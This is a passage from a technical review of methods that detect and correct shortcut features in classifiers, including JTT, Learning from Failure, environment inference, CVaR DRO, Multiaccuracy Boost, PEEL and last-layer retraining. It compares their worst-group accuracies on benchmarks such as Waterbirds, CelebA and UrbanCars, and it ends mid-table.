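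The two extremes have different explanations. In CivilComments, the error set contains 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, an enrichment of 8.58. The error set is therefore about 11% of the training data (96.9% / 8.58), roughly the share of comments that are toxic. All eight toxic groups have an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight non-toxic groups are below 0.1. The first model must have labelled nearly every comment non-toxic, so JTT came close to just giving the toxic class six times its normal weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that JTT can find hidden groups.

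In MultiNLI, the same calculation gives an error set of about 30% of the training pairs. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, is only 2.2 times as common in this set as in the full data. Few pairs contain a negation word, so most of the first model's mistakes are unrelated to this shortcut, and upweighting them does little to counteract it.

### Why upweighting the errors helps

When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The number of images from each group therefore seems to matter much more than which images they are.

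When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, to 80.7%. This may be because landbirds on water would then outweigh waterbirds on water by more than six to one (see the weights in the table), and the background would become a shortcut in the opposite direction, with water indicating a landbird. Liu and colleagues note that such drops may also occur because they had tuned λ for the full error set.

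A further experiment used the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that contradict the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. Even a perfect detector of minority examples would therefore not be enough if developers only upweighted what it found. On CelebA, this rule upweights non-blond women, who are already the largest group. About three-quarters of JTT's error set is blond women, who fit the shortcut but have the rare class label. JTT therefore succeeds partly by correcting class imbalance, which developers can also do directly because they know the class labels.

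### Training a deliberately biased model alongside

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two networks at the same time, one to exploit the shortcut and one to avoid it. They built on the idea that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images with random pairings, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour equally well in the training images.

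They also found that images that followed a harmful shortcut reached near-zero loss early in training. The loss on the other images rose at first and fell only later. To make the biased network favour the early pattern, they used a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. With q = 0.5, this factor is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1. Training with this loss therefore puts more emphasis than ordinary training on examples the network already gets right.

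Each example's weight in the other network's loss is

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's cross-entropy loss on the example and ℓ_D is the other network's. If the losses are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2. The weights change throughout training, whereas JTT makes one binary decision about each example.

On the coloured digits, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from ERM's 50.3% to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM, because that network had partly learned the digits as well as the colours. JTT also trains its first model with an ordinary loss, but avoids this problem by stopping training early.

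### Inferring groups before robust training

Other methods use a first model to divide the training data into groups, then apply a method designed for labelled groups. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, looked for two "environments" in which the first model's outputs have the most different relationship to the labels. Let Φ(x) be the first model's output and q_i(e) the probability that example i belongs to environment e. They keep the model fixed and choose the assignments that maximise

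$$\left| \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i) \right|_{w=1}$$

Changing the multiplier w makes every prediction more or less confident. More confidence lowers the loss on examples that the model classifies correctly and raises it on the others. These effects partly cancel in an environment that contains both kinds of example, so the derivative is largest when one environment holds the correct predictions and the other holds the errors. In Waterbirds, if the first model used only the background, one environment would contain both majority groups and the other would contain both minority groups.

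Creager and colleagues then ran group DRO on the two inferred environments. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. The method worked better on Waterbirds when the first model was only partly trained, which again suggests that stopping early matters. On CivilComments, with a smaller relative of BERT, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true groups.

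Clustering can find more than two groups. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) trains an ERM model, clusters each class's examples by their features in that model, and runs group DRO on the clusters. For each subclass on which ERM did poorly, one cluster contained most of its examples, along with some from outside the subclass. On a set of skin-lesion images, the clusters often split a single labelled subclass, which turned out to contain two distinct kinds of image. Such a split lowers the measured recall but may give group DRO more useful groups than the human labels do.

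SPARE, a later method, clusters the model's outputs after the first few epochs instead of its features at the end of training. It then samples examples to balance the clusters within each class. Like JTT, it uses a model from early in training, but it can separate groups that JTT would merge by dividing examples only into right and wrong predictions.

If developers can label the spurious attribute in a small sample, they can train a model to predict it directly, as Ghosal and Li did. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) also trains the predictor on its own guesses for unlabelled examples when its confidence passes a threshold. It splits the unlabelled data into parts and trains a separate predictor for each part on the remaining data, so that no predictor labels examples it trained on. It then runs group DRO with the predicted groups. Unlike the methods above, this one requires developers to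 know the attribute, but it does not need a first model whose mistakes reveal the groups.

### Where inference from errors breaks down

Creager and colleagues tested what happens when the first model does not rely on the shortcut. They coloured digits so that colour matched a binary label 85% of the time in training, and flipped a random share of the labels to control how well shape predicted them. When they flipped more than 20%, colour was the better cue, ERM relied on it, and environment inference did at least as well as a method that knew the true environments. When they flipped less than 10%, shape was the better cue and ERM generalised well, but environment inference failed. The first model had used shape, so its errors mostly reflected the flipped labels, and training the second model to be robust across the inferred groups moved it away from shape.

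Error correction can therefore make a good model worse. Wrong labels cause a related problem. A model that has learned the core feature will disagree with them, so JTT will upweight the mislabelled examples. This probably happens with the landbird species that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds.

A harmful shortcut can also be slow to learn. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called SpuCoSun to study this case. The task is to recognise one of four kinds of scene, and the shortcut is an added object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. In the version with a fast-to-learn shortcut, each object category contains one type of object, such as golf balls. In the slow version, each category contains three types, such as golf balls, basketballs and tennis balls, so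 the network takes longer to learn it. Each class has one majority group with 98.5% of its images and three minority groups with 0.5% each.

They also ran tests on four other image datasets. UrbanCars has two shortcuts instead of one, and SpuCoAnimals has four classes of birds and dogs. For each method, they tried 16 random settings and repeated the best three with three random seeds each. The table shows worst-group accuracy. All models are ResNet-50s, with CLIP pretraining for SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. The "group predictor" is the method from *Spread Spurious Attribute*, and group DRO uses the true groups.

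| Dataset | Groups | ERM | JTT | Environment inference | SPARE | Group predictor | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| CelebA | 4 | 78.7% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8% | 68.3% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0% | 57.4% | 64.9% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| SpuCoSun, fast | 16 | 21.9% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
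| SpuCoSun, slow | 16 | 29.3% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.7% | 65.5% |

The slow shortcut did less harm to ERM than the fast one but was harder for JTT and SPARE to correct. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 7.7 points lower on the slow version, and SPARE's was 4.1 points lower. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that learns the shortcut slowly uses some core features early in training. It classifies more minority examples correctly as a result, so JTT and SPARE group those examples with the majority.

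Their own results for environment inference don't support their broader conclusion that methods that infer groups struggle with slow shortcuts. Environment inference scored 1.5 points higher on the slow version than on the fast one, a difference within the variation between runs. They describe it as far behind the methods with true group labels, but it scored 65.9% and those methods scored between 65.5% and 69.9%. The group predictor did well on the slow version, as expected of a method that learns the attribute from labels.

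When there are several minority groups, JTT cannot balance them against each other, because it records only whether the first model was right. In SpuCoSun, it gives the same weight to errors from all 12 minority groups. True group labels don't solve the problem either. Averaged over all the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with 16. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in other ways, so this trend can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

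JTT's gain over ERM is also smaller on the original benchmarks in the new runs. Its scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are close to those from 2021, but the ERM baselines are much higher, so the gain falls from 14.1 to 3.0 points on Waterbirds and from 33.9 to 2.8 on CelebA. JTT now closes 54% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, down from 75% in 2021, and 26% on CelebA, down from 81%.

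### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors look for signs of a shortcut in a fully trained model, so there is no need to choose when to stop training. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute the average features of each class, called its centroid, and assign an example to the minority if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. For example, a waterbird on land may have features closer to those of the average landbird.

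They prove that this works in a simple model with two classes, one core feature of size 1 and one shortcut feature of size B that matches the label with probability ρ. The rule separates the two groups exactly when

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

B has to exceed only 1.05 if the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, but 2.24 if it matches 60% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore list weak shortcuts as a limitation.

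After finding the groups, the method rescales the features to suppress those that carry the shortcut, then refits the classifier. Its reported worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten random seeds, are 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. The average of 82.0% equals group DRO's and exceeds JTT's 77.4%. Much of the lead over JTT comes from CivilComments. On the other three datasets, the method averages 82.8%, compared with 80.1% for JTT and 86.0% for group DRO. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it reaches 70.2%, against 60.4% for JTT.

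This is the broader of the two recent tests, but most of it still uses ResNet-50 and BERT. The JTT scores on the four main benchmarks were taken from Liu and colleagues, not rerun under the same conditions. Li and colleagues also fitted the rescaling on validation data. The Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so minority examples are far more common there than in training. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence of whether the method could find 56 such images among 4,795.

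In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurs each training image and flags it if the trained model's prediction changes. He reasons that the network fits majority examples with a shared rule but memorises minority examples from fine details, which blurring destroys. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two minority groups, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because landbirds on land are so numerous, only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to minority groups.

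Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four resulting groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when balancing the true groups. The ERM baseline is low compared with those in the other papers, and the final score is below both published JTT results on Waterbirds.

The evidence is one run on one dataset with one blur setting, and Kumar did not compare the method with other detectors under matched conditions. Blurring removes details such as a bird's bill but leaves the background colour, so it could change predictions on minority images, and produce the same result, even if the network had learned to recognise birds and had memorised nothing. The test might also miss a shortcut that consists of fine detail, such as a small watermark, because blurring would remove the shortcut and leave the bird's coarse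 shape.

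## Repeating the correction

JTT corrects a first model's errors once. Developers can repeat the correction during training by recomputing the hard examples, so that the example weights follow the model's current mistakes. They can also repeat it after training by finding a shortcut that the model still uses and retraining with that shortcut corrected as well. Recomputing the hard examples too often can lower worst-group accuracy, and correcting one shortcut can increase the errors that another one causes.

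### Following the highest losses

CVaR DRO recomputes its hard examples at every step. It minimises the average loss of the worst-fitted fraction α of the training examples, without using group labels. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

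The upper limit on q_i prevents a single example from getting all the weight. On Waterbirds with α = 0.2, no image can have more than 1/959 of the weight, so the 959 images with the highest losses share it equally and the other 3,836 get none.

If a group makes up at least α of the data, its loss cannot exceed the value of the objective, because one allowed choice of q spreads the weight evenly over that group. With α = 0.2, this guarantee covers only the two majority groups in Waterbirds. Covering waterbirds on land would require shrinking the selected set to the size of that group, 56 images.

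Liu and colleagues compared CVaR DRO with ERM and JTT in their 2021 experiments with ResNet-50 and BERT. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% |

CVaR DRO made a large difference only on CelebA, where it also reduced average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%. The small gains elsewhere fit the earlier result by Hu and colleagues that reweighting individual examples generally leaves the ranking of classifiers by error rate unchanged. That result does not apply exactly, because training uses a loss instead of the error rate, but the CVaR DRO objective does not use information about which errors belong to the same group.

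Liu and colleagues also tracked which examples CVaR DRO selected on Waterbirds, using α = 0.2, the value with the best validation results. They report that the share of waterbirds on land in the selected set varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% in JTT's error set. The 10% figure can't be exact if the selected set has 959 images, since all 56 waterbirds on land would be only 5.8% of it. When the share was lowest, the set included about 20% of these birds, no more than a random fifth of the training data would.

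On CelebA, the chosen α of 0.00852 gives a set of 1,387 images, exactly the number of blond men, but the set contains only about 13% of the blond men. JTT's error set contains nearly 95% of them, but it is about ten times larger and so spreads the weight over many other examples.

The changing selection may also make training unstable. Giving a group more weight lowers its loss, so its examples drop out of the selected set and their weight immediately becomes zero. Group DRO lowers a group's weight gradually.

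### How often to refresh the error set

To test whether recomputing the error set is itself harmful, Liu and colleagues added this step to JTT. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and built the error set as usual. Then, at regular intervals while the final model trained, they replaced the set with that model's current errors. They retuned all the settings for each interval.

| Error set refreshed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
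|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Liu and colleagues found that refreshing the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Refreshing it every 30 epochs made no difference, and every 50 epochs gave the best score, 1.9 points above a fixed set. That advantage may be chance, since Sagawa and colleagues gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a similar score on the same test set. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, but their results show only that frequent refreshing lowered accuracy for a ResNet-50 on this one dataset.

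A likely reason is that the weights change abruptly. With the upweighting factor of 100 from the main Waterbirds experiment, an image that leaves the error set loses 99% of its weight at once. The final model soon fits the upweighted images, so the next refresh removes many of them and adds the images it now misclassifies. In a 300-epoch run, refreshing every 10 epochs can cause 29 such changes, while refreshing every 50 can cause five.

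### Adding corrections to the model

Boosting, an older family of methods, also repeatedly corrects a model's mistakes. It trains a series of simple models, each concentrating on the examples that the previous models together still get wrong, and combines them all to make the final prediction. JTT, by contrast, uses its first model only to choose the weights, so the final model has to learn everything itself.

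Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, apply a similar idea to subgroups without labels. They start from a trained classifier that gives each input x a probability f(x) of having label 1. A simple learning algorithm, the auditor, uses a small labelled dataset to predict the residual f(x) − y, which is positive where the classifier's probability is too high. The auditor can be a linear regression with an L2 penalty or a small decision tree. The algorithm, called Multiaccuracy Boost, works as follows:

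1. Divide the inputs into those that the original classifier labels 0 and those that it labels 1.
2. Using fresh data, fit an auditor h to the residuals on all inputs, and another on each of the two parts.
3. Average h(x)(f(x) − y) for each auditor and take the largest result. If it is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, update the predictions on the inputs that this auditor covers, with step size η, and return to step 2:

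$$f_{\text{new}}(x) \;\propto\; e^{-\eta\, h(x)}\, f(x)$$

The update lowers the probability where the auditor expects it to be too high and raises it where the auditor expects it to be too low. The original classifier does not change, and each correction stays in the final predictor. (In this algorithm, α is a tolerance and not a fraction of the data.)

If the auditor can reliably learn every test c in some class C, the final predictor satisfies

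$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(x)\,\bigl(f(x) - y\bigr)\right] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

For example, c(x) could be 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The condition then limits how much the predictions for that subgroup can be too high on average. A second test with the opposite sign limits how much they can be too low. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy, because a predictor that gives probability 0.5 to every member of a group with balanced labels would pass both tests.

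Kim and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most proportional to the original classifier's average loss divided by α². They also limit the harm to a subgroup S that the auditor can detect. If S makes up at least a share γ of the data and α is at most βγ, then

$$\text{error}_S(f_{\text{final}}) \;\le\; 3\,\text{error}_S(f_{\text{original}}) + 4\beta$$

For a subgroup with 5% of the data and an error rate of 2%, choosing β = 0.01 guarantees only that the error stays below 10%. It also requires α = 0.0005, so 1/α² is four million. Kim and colleagues call the bound on harm very pessimistic, and their face experiments needed only five to seven rounds.

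One of those experiments used a second set of face photographs to correct a gender classifier trained on CelebA. The auditor received compressed image features but no race labels. The table gives error rates before and after the corrections, and after retraining the network's last two layers on the same new data instead.

| Group | Original classifier | Audit and correct | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
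| Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Women's error rate halved, but men's rose more than fourfold. Men are 79% of this dataset, so the overall error rate calculated from the group figures fell only from 5.4% to 4.9%, although the paper's table gives 4.1%. Retraining did about as well for women and harmed men less. The audit loop's main advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so a customer who cannot retrain a commercial model could still use it.

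In a second test, on a smaller and more balanced dataset, the images the auditor scored highest in the first round were all of women. In the second round, after one correction, they were all of dark-skinned women. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, compared with 6.8% after retraining.

### Correcting one shortcut at a time

A classifier may still rely on one shortcut after developers correct another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Neither matches in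 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%).

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models with labels for both shortcuts or for only one. They report the gap between accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set and accuracy on images where one or both shortcuts contradict the label. The table converts these gaps to accuracies.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Training proportions | Only background contradicts | Only object contradicts | Both contradict |
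|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

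With labels for only one shortcut, both methods made the model more vulnerable to the other shortcut. For example, group DRO with background labels raised accuracy from 82.3% to 91.8% on images where only the background contradicted the label, but lowered it from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object contradicted it. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts contradicted the label still rose in every case.

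Using labels for both shortcuts avoided the trade-off, but subsampling to equal groups left only 80 of the 8,000 training images, because two of the eight combinations of label, background and object have only 10 images each. This probably explains why accuracy fell to 71.1% even on data with the same group proportions as the training set.

Methods that infer the shortcut from errors have the same problem, because a network may learn different shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of ordinary training, the model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues ran JTT with first models trained for one epoch and for two:

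| Training of JTT's first model | Only background contradicts | Only object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Two epochs | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

One extra epoch changed which shortcut JTT corrected. Compared with ERM, the one-epoch version handled the background shortcut better but the object shortcut slightly worse, and the two-epoch version did the reverse.

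The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers use watermarks as a cue for cartons, because many carton images in the training data contain them. Adding a watermark to every validation image lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which Li and colleagues treat as greater reliance on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is only three images. Most of the other increases they report for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are also small, so the UrbanCars results provide much better evidence of a trade-off.

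Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, distinguish strong shortcuts, on which models rely heavily, from weak ones. In their tests, models trained on isolated objects with watermarks generalised better than those trained on images with natural backgrounds, and models trained with both cues fell in between. The researchers therefore warn that removing a weak shortcut may push a model towards a stronger one. The tests support this warning only indirectly, because they varied the cues in the training images and did not correct a trained model.

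One solution is to correct all known shortcuts together. Li and colleagues create a version of the training images for each shortcut, changing only that cue, and train a separate final layer on each version. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 94.6% when only the background did not match the label, 94.0% when only the object did not match, and 90.8% when neither matched. The method needs no group labels, but developers must know what the shortcuts are and how to edit them.

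### Why the worst case improves while other groups get worse

Alavi explains these trade-offs with an extension of the two-cue calculation at the start of this report. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the model sees one core cue and several shortcuts whose errors are independent given the label. A cue that is right with probability u has a strength of

$$s = \log \frac{u}{1-u}$$

To correct a shortcut, developers edit the training images so that it takes random values. It then no longer predicts the label, and logistic regression with unlimited data gives it no weight. For a group where the core cue is right, the model's margin is

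$$M = s_{\text{core}} \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{agree with label}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncorrected,}\\ \text{contradict label}}} s_j$$

The model classifies the group correctly if M is above zero and wrongly otherwise.

In one of Alavi's simulations, the core cue is right 80% of the time and has a strength of 1.39. Shortcuts A, B and C are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time and have strengths of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The table gives the margin for each group. A negative margin means that the model gets the group wrong.

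| Shortcuts that contradict the label | No correction | A corrected | A and B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.73 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| C | 5.92 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| B | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
| A | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| A and C | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| A and B | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| A, B and C | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Before any correction, the model fails on two groups. Correcting A raises the lowest margin from −3.96 to −1.01 but causes two more groups to fail, those where B contradicts the label and A does not. In those groups, A had helped the core cue outweigh B. On examples drawn in the training proportions with a correct core cue, the model's error rate rises from 0.6% to 12%. Correcting B as well fixes every group. C can stay uncorrected because it is weaker than the core cue.

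The lowest margin always belongs to the group where every uncorrected shortcut contradicts the label. This margin equals the core cue's strength minus the strengths of those shortcuts, so each correction raises it. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall in this model, though it may stay at zero until the lowest margin becomes positive. Correcting a shortcut changes a group from right to wrong when the shortcut agreed with the label in that group and was at least as strong as the group's margin before the correction.

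The paper is a single-author preprint by Alavi, who discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and an AI system reviewed them. The rule is easy to check because independent evidence is additive on the log-odds scale.

Deep networks follow the rule approximately. Alavi tested every combination of corrections on the images of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts. Of 512 changes in group accuracy, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. Accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average when the corrected shortcut had been offsetting another that still contradicted the label. The one failed prediction was that further corrections would not affect groups whose contradicting shortcuts had all been corrected already. These groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to the weak core cue, since the remaining shortcuts had led the network to the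 right label on images where that cue was wrong.

Correcting some shortcuts did not make the networks ignore others either. In a version with eight shortcuts, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four contradicted the label. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background contradicted the label, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%.

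### A loop driven by the model's mistakes

Alavi's training procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), keeps a growing list of edits and retrains with all of them. Its mistake-driven version finds candidate shortcuts as follows:

1. For each class, collect held-out images that the model gets wrong or classifies with little confidence. Also collect the training images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
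2. Have a vision–language model caption both sets, and look for differences in setting or context. A language model turns these into hypotheses, such as "a seaside setting", and discards those about the object itself.
3. Edit images to remove or add each suspected shortcut.
4. Keep an edit if it moves the model's margin more than an irrelevant edit of the same kind does.
5. Check a sample of the edited images, and reject edit types that change the object too often.
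6. Add the remaining edits to the list, retrain from the original pretrained weights with every edit on the list, and return to step 1.

Training images that the model classifies confidently show which features it has learned to rely on, and difficult images often lack those features. On UrbanCars, for example, the background contradicted the label in about three-quarters of the difficult images and almost none of the confidently classified ones. The procedure uses the difficult images to suggest an edit, then applies that edit throughout the training set, whereas JTT upweights the difficult images.

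Alavi ran the loop with two kinds of edit. Exact edits came from a library of the operations used to build the benchmarks, such as replacing the background behind a cut-out bird. Generated edits came from an image-editing model that followed text instructions. The table gives worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50, and the column for group labels shows the best result among the tested methods that used these labels. Spawrious is a dataset of four dog breeds in which the dogs' locations act as the shortcut.

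| Dataset | ERM | Best with group labels | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% | not available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1% | 80.1% | not available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, several locations per breed | 34.1% | 44.1% | not available | 46.5% |

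With exact edits, the loop beat every method that uses group labels on the three datasets where such edits exist. However, the language model only had to choose from a few operations already known to be relevant, which Alavi describes as a test of selecting edits, not discovering new ones. The competing methods also ran without a search over their settings. JTT scored 80.6% on Waterbirds in these runs, below the published 86.7%.

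Generated edits are closer to what developers would have in practice, and their results are much weaker. With them, the procedure improved on ERM on five of the six datasets but beat the best method with group labels on only one. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the automatic check changed the background type. On CelebA, the procedure identified gender as the shortcut but could not edit it reliably. In one run, the audit removed the direct gender edit and left a beard edit and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edit remained and the loop returned the ERM model.

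These experiments provide little evidence on whether repeating the loop helps. Alavi ran only one round with generated edits. When he supplied a list of candidate edits by hand, the loop found every shortcut in the first round and nothing new in the second. In one run with mistake-driven proposals, the loop found the watermark only in the second round, after it had corrected the background.

More rounds also bring more chances to accept a bad edit, such as one that replaces the bird but keeps the old label. If a share δ of the edits does this, the core cue is right with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ instead of p. In the three-shortcut example with A and B corrected, the model can tolerate bad edits in up to a third of the data. Real networks can be more fragile. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, with only the background corrected, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4%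 to 63.4%, although the theory had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Accounting for class imbalance gives a tolerance of 3%, which fits better, but Alavi made this adjustment only after seeing the result.

### When to stop

The safest starting point is to keep the error set fixed. Developers who want to try refreshing it can compare a few long refresh intervals with the fixed set, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. An empty error set may only mean that the model has memorised the training examples, so it is not a good reason to stop.

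The audit loop stops when the largest average in step 3 is at most α. Each check needs fresh data, or the auditor may start to correct noise. If data is scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample with added noise to reduce overfitting. Developers should also track each known group's error rate and stop if the harm to a previously accurate group outweighs the gains elsewhere.

One possible rule is to retrain after each newly found shortcut until no single edit changes any prediction. This works well in the three-shortcut example, where it stops after A and B, but it can stop too early in a network that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose the core cue has a strength of 1 and two uncorrected shortcuts each have a strength of 0.8. When both shortcuts agree with the label, the margin is 2.6, and reversing either one lowers it to 1.0, so no single edit changes the prediction. But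 when both contradict the label, the margin is −0.6 and the model predicts incorrectly.

PEEL instead stops when no candidate edit moves the margin significantly more than an irrelevant edit of the same kind. In the three-shortcut example, it would go on to correct C unnecessarily, but it would not stop while the model was clearly using a candidate shortcut. It cannot detect a shortcut that is not among the candidates.

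Alavi also gives a bound on the final model's error after such edits. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, it is

$$\text{error after edits} \;\le\; \text{ordinary error} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1 - \delta_t}$$

Here Γ_t is the share of accepted edits of type t that change the model's prediction, and δ_t is the share that wrongly change the core feature. With an ordinary error of 2%, Γ_t = 3% and δ_t = 5%, the bound is about 5.2%. Developers must estimate these figures on images that were not used to find the edits. The bound also assumes that the check on edits does not favour particular images. It covers only one edit at a time, so developers still need to test combinations of shortcuts separately, since the worst group is often the one where several shortcuts contradict the label at once.

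## Retraining only the last layer

The methods described so far train the whole network, but the fault may lie only in its final layer. With two labels, this layer combines the network's features z(x) into a single score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

A network can fail on minority groups because its learned features hold too little information about the core feature, or because the last layer's weights w favour the shortcut. In the second case, developers can keep the learned features and refit only w and the bias b.

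### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call this approach deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the features of held-out examples that have group labels.
3. Randomly subsample these examples to equal group sizes.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of this balanced set.
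5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

Writing B for the balanced set, the fit in step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w \cdot z(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

In B, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. The L1 penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength λ is the only setting to tune.

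The table gives worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 and BERT. The group DRO figures are those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021.

| Dataset | ERM | Refit on training data | Refit on held-out data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
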